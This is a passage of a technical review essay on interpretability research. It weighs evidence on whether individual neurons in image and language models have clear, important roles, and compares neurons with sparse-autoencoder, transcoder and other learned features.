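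The test also needs a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in them. For neurons, a simple control would be to shuffle the triggers, so that each imaginary neuron gets one trigger from each of several real ones, and give these to the same judges. Finding one main job in 90 per cent of the real neurons would be impressive if the judges also found one in 5 per cent of the shuffled neurons, but not if they found one in 70 per cent.

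Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which also draws on MIT Technology Review, includes three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

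"Hunch" seems a fair word for the boldest claims, which rest on small samples and Cammarata's own judgement. It seems less fair for the retrained InceptionV1, which other people can inspect. Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. We can know that a neuron's main role relates to the Titanic without knowing how the model detects that a passage is about the Titanic, or how it uses that information. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

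In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises both Goodfire pieces and accepts much of the evidence, but points out that researchers took up this kind of work partly to anticipate what models will do in untested situations. Knowing a neuron's main role on ordinary text helps less with that. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode is rare in the text that Tigges and colleagues used, but it might be the main one in a different set of documents.

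Goodfire also has a commercial interest in how people receive this work. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during talks about buying Goodfire or partnering with it. This interest makes outside tests more valuable, though it is no reason to think the results are wrong. Shone and Dunlap's experiments are one such test, but they concern outputs and so don't check the 90 per cent figure. In late November 2026 inneratom-ai announced a labelling study that would check it.

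## Does the network's behaviour depend on particular neurons?

A neuron can have one clear role and still barely affect what the network does. This was the main experimental objection to studying single neurons before polysemanticity became the usual one. Several studies from 2018 onwards found that neurons which look meaningful matter no more to the network's behaviour than other neurons, and some found that they matter less.

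### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each neuron in several image classifiers a score for class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to the rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

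They then switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. If selective neurons were more important, switching them off should have raised the error more. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095, which is close to zero. In an 11-layer network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons again did no more damage than removing others.

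Morcos and colleagues also had reason to think that heavy dependence on single neurons is a sign that a network will do poorly on new images. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the researchers removed more neurons. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images were also less affected by losing neurons than the five that did worst. Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so any given neuron is more likely to be in use.

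All this is good evidence that class selectivity is a poor guide to importance. It is much weaker evidence that meaningful neurons are unimportant, because a neuron can have a clear role without responding mainly to one class. A curve detector should fire for wheels, plates and snail shells, so it would get a low selectivity score even if the network needed it to recognise all three. This may be part of the reason for the negative correlation in early layers, where we would expect such detectors. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features.

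In a better-known case from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracks sentiment, such as whether a review is positive or negative, in a network they had trained only to predict text. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest removed this "sentiment neuron". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that this barely affected the network's ability to detect and label sentiment. But also in 2019, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. The early results for language are therefore mixed, and the sentiment neuron alone is weak evidence for any general conclusion.

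### Training a network to do without them

Removing a neuron from a finished network can't tell us whether the network had to develop neurons of that kind in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. Training an image classifier normally means reducing a measure of its classification error. They added a second term:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

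Training pushes errors down, and it also pushes selectivity down when α is negative and up when α is positive. The network's last layer was left out because its neurons stand for the classes and so have to be selective.

In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on new images by more than 2 per cent. In another, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity even slightly made the networks perform significantly worse.

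Training might have only moved the selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of neurons. The score for single neurons would then fall while the network went on working in much the same way. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixtures. These had become less selective too, so the penalty seems to have suppressed selectivity in general.

The experiment shows that a network can classify images well without class-selective neurons in its middle layers, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. If it has learned to depend on them, removing them could make it classify less accurately.

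It is also not obvious why more selectivity does harm. Part of the reason may be that forcing an early neuron to favour one class would ruin any edge or curve detector that serves many classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos got broadly similar results when they applied the extra term only to the last three layers before the output.

### Stronger hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos thought that much of the trouble came from vague claims. In their paper on falsifiability, they took one idea about neurons and rewrote it until an experiment could refute it:

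| Strength | Hypothesis | What is wrong or better |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | No result could count against it. |
| Weak | If feature selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. | Such neurons could exist without mattering. |
| Average | If the best accuracy requires feature selectivity, removing single selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It names an experiment and a result, but no rival explanation. |
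| Strong | Removing neurons that are selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a *direction* for curves should do more damage. | It predicts where the damage will be and tests a rival idea. |

The arguments for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 mostly support the weak hypothesis. Morcos and colleagues tested something like the average hypothesis, but with classes instead of features. Researchers could test the strong hypothesis by removing the curve detectors and checking whether InceptionV1 gets worse at recognising round things in particular.

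Removing a neuron can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one neuron cuts its accuracy on ski resorts from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to miss. It may not fall at all if the network gets slightly better at other classes, perhaps because it no longer mistakes other snowy scenes for ski resorts.

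Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed class-selective neurons from networks. This made the networks worse at specific classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. The result is a good reply to the original objection because it shows that a neuron with little effect on average accuracy may still matter a great deal to particular classes. But the damaged class wasn't always the one the neuron was selective for, so a neuron's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to which classes depended on it.

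Networks that produce images allow a more direct test. In *GAN Dissection* (2019), David Bau and colleagues identified sets of neurons that control whether things such as windows or people appear in the generated images. Leavitt and Morcos cite this as an example of good research, because a weaker study would have shown only that some neurons are active when windows appear. However, the evidence is for sets of neurons rather than individual ones, and later work on language models has also mostly focused on sets.

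### Six neurons after "an"

Removing neurons one at a time can be misleading if several do the same job. Suppose six neurons help a model choose between two words. Each adds 1 to a score s, and the model gives the right word a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s). With all six working, s is 6 and the probability is 99.8 per cent. Removing any one of them lowers s to 5, but the probability only falls to 99.3 per cent. Removing all six lowers s to 0 and the probability to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

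Testing these six neurons separately would show effects of about 0.4 percentage points each, which add up to 2.5 points, but their effect as a group is almost 50 points.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a real group that behaves rather like this. They studied Llama 3.1 8B without choosing in advance which behaviours to look for. For each of ten million passages, they estimated how much each MLP neuron influenced the model's most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the token's log probability changes with that activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Then they linked neurons that appeared together in this selection more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a standard clustering algorithm to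 divide the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities.

One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". To test it, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 passages ending in "an" and compared the model's predictions before and after removing neurons. They measured the change with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) / q(token) )

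The sum is over every possible next token, where p is the model's normal probability for that token and q is its probability after the intervention. The KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If the model was originally certain of a token and now gives it a probability of one half, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. If it now gives that token less than 1 per cent, the KL divergence is more than 4.6.

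| What the researchers removed | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All MLP neurons in the six layers, except four "always-on" ones | 3.15 |
| All MLP neurons in the six layers, except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

The always-on neurons are those that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all passages, whatever the passage is about. Keeping just ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers was almost as good as keeping all of them. Removing six random neurons instead had almost no effect on most passages, but this is a very weak baseline because most neurons do little on any given token.

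Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons raise the probability of words that would be wrong after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

Shilov and colleagues then tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 passages where the group had already passed their tests. This time they kept the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off, except for the always-on ones. The mean KL divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and 4.56 with none. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The neurons that were already switched off can't have compensated for the missing one.

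Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 accounts for most of the effect by itself, giving a KL divergence of 0.68. Adding the layer 5 neuron lowers the divergence to 0.07, about as good as using all six. Yet removing the layer 14 neuron hardly changes the model's behaviour, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 together bring the divergence down to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

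If we considered the six neurons one at a time, we would conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on any one of them, although it clearly depends on the six together. Craver's test for parts of a mechanism would therefore fail here, as it does for one of a person's two kidneys.

Other groups of neurons have less redundancy. Shilov and colleagues describe seven neurons that help the model repeat a name from earlier in the passage, such as the name of a file. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a single neuron may have almost no effect or a very large one, and we can't tell which from its activation alone.

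Attention heads can also compensate for each other, sometimes by changing their behaviour when others are disabled. Kevin Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence. When they disabled these heads, "backup" heads that normally do little of this copying took over. In such cases, ablating a part measures its contribution minus whatever its replacements add.

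Redundancy may partly explain away the results of Morcos and colleagues. In 2018, Amjad and colleagues got the same results when they removed one neuron at a time, but selectivity seemed mildly useful when they removed many together. However, redundancy could also hide the importance of *unselective* neurons. It would explain why selective neurons look no more important than the others only if selective neurons have more backups, which these experiments don't establish.

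### How few neurons are enough?

A more useful approach is to look for a set of neurons that accounts for a whole behaviour. Researchers usually require that keeping only those neurons preserves the behaviour and that removing only those neurons destroys it.

Arora and colleagues measure these with two scores. Let m(M) be some measure of the behaviour in the full model, such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Let m(C) be the same measure when only the circuit C works normally and every other unit is stuck at its average, m(not C) the measure when only the circuit is stuck, and m(∅) the measure when everything is. Then:

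faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything stuck. If it is 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. If it is 0.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

The two scores reveal different mistakes. If two groups of neurons could each choose the verb alone, a circuit made of just one group would have high faithfulness but poor completeness, because the other group could still choose the verb after the first was removed. In a smaller example, the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons for "an" are nearly enough by themselves, but removing them raises the KL divergence only to 0.65, compared with 4.56 when all six are removed.

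In the study that traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word position, so the number of different neurons may be even smaller. The count also depends on how researchers rank the neurons. With an older way of estimating each neuron's contribution, the same model seemed to need larger circuits. A better method might lead to smaller ones, so 200 is best read as an upper limit.

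However, this result shows only that 200 neurons are enough to choose between "is" and "are" once the rest of the model has narrowed the next word down to a verb. The test holds the other neurons at their average over a set of similar sentences, and those averages still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

The same few neurons can serve several arithmetic tasks. According to Shilov and colleagues, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same Llama model that perform addition in base 10. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about hours, weekdays and months. For example, to work out which month comes five months after October, it could add 5 to 10 as it would in an ordinary sum.

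This kind of reuse is stronger evidence than a small circuit for one task. If we search 460,000 neurons for a few that can choose between two verbs, we may find some that happen to help on those particular sentences. It is less likely that they would also help with questions about the calendar.

Shilov and colleagues used these addition neurons to check their method. For each kind of question, they listed the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest estimated influence. The lists included 14 of the 15 known neurons for questions about weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition. Their quick estimate can therefore find candidates, but it misses some of the neurons that matter.

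### One passage in ten

Researchers chose to study agreement and addition partly because they expected to find something tidy. To see how common such cases are, Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on almost nine million new passages. A group of up to 128 neurons counted as explaining a passage if, in at least one layer, removing the group changed the prediction a lot (a KL divergence of at least 0.7) and removing the layer's other neurons changed it only a little (at most 0.2). As before, the always-on neurons stayed in place. Removing all the layer's neurons except the always-on ones also had to change the prediction a lot, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain.

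Their groups of neurons explained 10.3 per cent of passages. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when one group had to account for at least four layers together, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Much smaller groups, with at most 16 neurons, still explained at least one layer for 6.7 per cent of passages.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller run that allowed a direct comparison, the real groups explained 9.9 per cent of passages and the shuffled ones 2.9 per cent. The shuffled groups may have done even that well because sometimes only one neuron in a layer matters, so any group containing it passes the test. But the real groups explained more than three times as many passages, which shows that it usually matters which neurons are grouped together.

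"Explained" overstates this result, because the model still has all its attention heads and all the neurons in the layers outside the test. Shilov and colleagues say that their explanation is partial and covers only what certain layers contribute to the prediction.

However, the true share of passages with small groups could be well above 10 per cent. The method looks only at the last position in a passage, so it misses neurons that act at earlier positions. In any one run, it also assigns each neuron to a single group, even if the neuron contributes to several behaviours. The ranking also misses some neurons that matter, as it did for addition.

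Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort about 5,300 of the small groups of neurons into categories by behaviour. Completing common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42 per cent, and holding back a particular word, such as "fraction", for another 20 per cent. Only 3.7 per cent were for retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, copying from the passage and doing arithmetic. Some of the labels may be wrong, but it is clear enough that most of the known groups do small jobs. Knowing which neurons complete "each other" is not much help in finding out why a model gave someone bad medical advice.

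This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. A neuron can have one job even when the result depends on thousands of neurons and no small group accounts for it.

### Counting neurons on every token

We can also ask how many neurons a model needs at a time, whatever it is doing. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which they studied modes. On each token, they kept only the neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the expert blocks raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

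The neurons that are kept differ from token to token, so the 92.2 per cent removed on any one token are not useless. The result means that a neuron's weak activations mostly don't matter to the model, so a description that covers only its strong activations may be good enough.

A 2.9 per cent rise in the average loss could come from a small change on every token or a large change on a few. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, measured in natural logarithms, so that it rises by 0.058. This would happen if the probability of each correct token fell by about 6 per cent of its value. It would also happen if 99 per cent of tokens were unaffected and the loss on each of the rest rose by 5.8, which means dividing the probability of the correct token by about 330. If those were the tokens where the model has to reason carefully, removing the weak activations would matter a lot.

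inneratom-ai measured the same thing in 23 models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The procedure was to fix the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and find out how many neurons each model had to keep. As models got larger, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed went up:

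| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The 7.8 per cent figure from Tigges and colleagues also looks less impressive in this light. They left their model's "shared expert", a block of neurons that processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons too, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together reduced this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss, which is still a small minority.

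The falling share helps anyone who wants to describe neurons one at a time, because a neuron that matters on fewer tokens probably has less for a description to cover. For someone who wants to explain a particular prediction, the number matters more, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word.

The numbers may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, larger models make better predictions, so 2.9 per cent of their loss is a smaller amount and the test is stricter for them, though this probably accounts for only a little of the twentyfold rise. Second, the strength of a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. When Shilov and colleagues built their groups from the neurons with the strongest activations, the groups explained only 2.7 per cent of passages, slightly less than the shuffled groups did. Taking into account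 how sensitive the prediction was to each neuron raised this to 9.9 per cent. A model might therefore need far fewer than 286,000 neurons if researchers chose them by their effects.

Keeping every prediction accurate is also much harder than explaining one feature of one prediction. The figure of 200 neurons for agreement is consistent with the hundreds of thousands in this table, because the larger set is needed to get everything right at once, including the topic, the spelling and the tone.

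### Facts with more than one path

Recalling facts was expected to be the hardest case for studying individual neurons, because earlier researchers had found that a fact seems to be spread over many of them, which suggested that no one could read it from any of them. Shone and Dunlap tested this by switching neurons off in Llama 3.1 8B until the model got a fact wrong, and by looking at what the neurons involved contribute to its output.

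They usually had to change many neurons to make the model give a wrong answer, which confirms the first half of the objection. They conclude that the model recalls a fact through several paths. The second half of the objection doesn't follow, however, because the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For example, a model might recall who wrote the fourth Gospel by combining neurons that promote words about the Bible, the names of apostles and the name "John". Each neuron would be easy to interpret, even though none contains the fact.

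Deleting the "John" neuron to remove the fact from the model probably wouldn't work, because other paths would still lead to the fact. The deletion might well also damage the model's information about John the Ripper. Identifying which fact the model is retrieving is easier, since several readable neurons should point towards the same answer.

It would help to know whether neurons that don't affect the answer look just as related to the fact as those that do. On a question about the Gospels, many of the active neurons probably have something to do with religion, including ones that make no difference to the answer. If both groups look equally related, then relatedness shows what the passage is about, not how the model found the name.

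## Are learned features better units than neurons?

Researchers who find a layer's neurons hard to interpret can look for other directions in the same layer, often with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, and each direction is a learned feature. If the network computes with these features and its neurons carry only mixtures of them, the features should be better units than the neurons. But the features come from a second training process, which may add structure that the network doesn't have.

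### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion positions in text. Let x be the list of 512 activations at one position. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, works out how strongly each learned feature is present:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here b and c are lists of constants, and each row of W holds the weights with which one feature reads the neurons. The result f is called the sparse code, because ReLU sets most of its entries to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

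x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one learned feature, with a length of 1. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to reduce

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features. A larger λ gives a sparser code but a less accurate reconstruction. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f.

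Suppose there are only two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ. It can also use 5 times the third direction alone, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third direction. With λ = 0.1, training would favour 4.95 over 5, because the smaller penalty lowers the loss by more than the small error raises it.

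The loss doesn't measure what a feature means or how later layers use the activations, so it doesn't guarantee that a feature will be readable or that it will affect the model's predictions in the way its label suggests.

A transcoder has nearly the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders that have more hidden units than the block but activate only a few at a time. Transcoders make circuits easier to trace. A sparse autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so it is hard to tell from the weights how one feature leads to another through an MLP block. A transcoder replaces the block with units that researchers can follow one by one. In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion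 parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

### Comparisons with neurons

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, so that he wouldn't judge a unit only by what activated it most strongly. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

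A test using a language model gave a similar result. Given a description of a unit, the model predicted whether the unit makes a particular token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Some features would have been almost impossible to find by looking at neurons. One fires on DNA sequences, but DNA makes up only a tiny part of what activates the neuron most similar to it. This is strong evidence that features are better units than neurons in the model studied, which had only 512 neurons. The advantage would probably be smaller in a large model if Cammarata is right that most neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

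Most of the other comparisons use image classifiers. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activate it most. In an early layer with 256 neurons, they used a standard clustering method to find 256 other directions, which scored higher than the neurons. Having more directions to choose from can't explain this, since there were as many directions as neurons. However, the method groups images with similar activations, so some of its advantage probably came from how it works. Its directions also scored higher than those from a sparse autoencoder.

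In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, with the most remaining variation. In one layer, 42 components account for 80 per cent of the variance, while it takes 2,782 neurons to do the same. This is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because the difference follows largely from how principal components are defined. No other 42 directions could account for more of the variance.

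Dey and colleagues also removed principal components and neurons cumulatively, starting with those that vary most. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons did, as we would expect if each component carries more of the variation. In their user study, people found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. This result is more informative, because principal components are not defined in a way that makes them interpretable.

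Principal components are a rotation of the neuron axes. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of an AlexNet at random, most of its concept detectors disappeared. The two results are consistent if neurons are much better units than random directions but worse than carefully chosen ones.

The largest human study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), recruited 481 people for three experiments. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. For each neuron tested, the researchers took the 300 images that activate it most, split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation,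 a relative of the sparse autoencoder that allows only positive weights.

| Contrasting images | Network | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any category | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes find the answer without seeing the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, people could pick the image without a monkey. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from categories similar to those of the activating images, which they say only partly solved the problem.

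Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the gap is larger than it looks. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 52 per cent of the neuron trials in the second experiment and 70 per cent of the others. The two networks looked about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 looked more interpretable when judged by learned directions.

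But each learned direction came from images that a single neuron responds to, so the study shows that researchers can separate one neuron's images into cleaner groups. It doesn't test a dictionary for a whole layer.

### Checking against known units

These ratings show that learned features are easier to read than neurons, but not that networks compute with them. To test that, researchers need a network whose units they already know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built one in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) by training a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at any position. The block's output is therefore a sum of at most eight directions from a list of 8,192, the kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder is trained to find.

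The neurons of this model are unusually readable. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 of them and used these to sort new examples into active and silent ones. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and 67 per cent for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. (The test may miss some secondary meanings, because it favours examples with strong activations.)

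Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one block, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every real neuron, they found the learned feature whose direction was closest to the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

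A similarity of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. This is better than chance, since the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, but it is poor given that the conditions suited the method perfectly. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was only 3.8 per cent, so a dictionary can rebuild a layer's output quite accurately even when most of its directions are wrong.

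The transcoder may do better because it must also learn when each unit should be active. Sharing the block's design gave it some advantage, but it still scored higher, 0.66 against 0.38, when both methods could use only four features at a time. The model is tiny, and its neurons mostly track simple things in stories, so the exact scores may not carry over to large models.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the one with 8,192. Each neuron in the imitation drew mainly on about 150 of the originals. One combined a neuron that predicts words for parts of the body after "own" with another that predicts expressions of time after "upon". In a network like this, the original neurons would be much better units than the new ones, if a method could recover them. But the researchers created the shortage of neurons on purpose, so we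 can't infer from this how much ordinary networks mix their features.

### One dictionary or many?

If a sparse autoencoder discovers a network's own features, different autoencoders should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be split further). They tested whether autoencoders find such a set, mostly using eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features.

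Researchers tested completeness by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 without a close counterpart in the smallest one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary had larger errors on text where such features were active, so it was missing information.

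Training a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because its features may combine things the network represents separately. Suppose a network has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with those six directions needs two of them to represent a blue square, but a dictionary with a direction for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature even if the network never treats blue squares as a special case. In the two-neuron example, (0.6, 0.8) beat the other two directions for the same reason.

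Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the *directions* in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

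This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are not atomic. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which a model would need to answer questions about him.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

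Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a small language model shared 42 per cent of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. The unshared features weren't all noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the proportion of unshared features. With nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 per cent of each dictionary's features still appeared in none of the others.

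The 30 per cent figure depends on the method. Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older kind of autoencoder, which penalises total activation. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Still, the lower overlap between larger dictionaries counts against the hope that they will settle on the true list of features.

Dictionaries also reconstruct the activations imperfectly. In the GPT-2 layer, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the number of features rose 128-fold, but the last doubling reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14. Researchers often report instead how much of the model's performance remains when they replace the activations with the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79 per cent of what the MLP layer contributes to prediction, and one with 131,072 features recovered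 94.5 per cent.

Even a very high recovery percentage may correspond to a substantial drop in performance. Suppose a model's average loss is 3 and rises to 10 when researchers set a layer to zero. Learned features that recover 98 per cent of the difference leave a loss of 3.14, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of every correct token by about 1.15. Using neurons as units adds no such error. Researchers also don't have to train anything to find neurons, which are the same in every analysis of the network.

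### Features in untrained networks

A method that discovers what a network has learned should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the features and used each description to judge where in a text the feature was active.

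The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. But the scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the similarity wasn't because any description could score well on the test.

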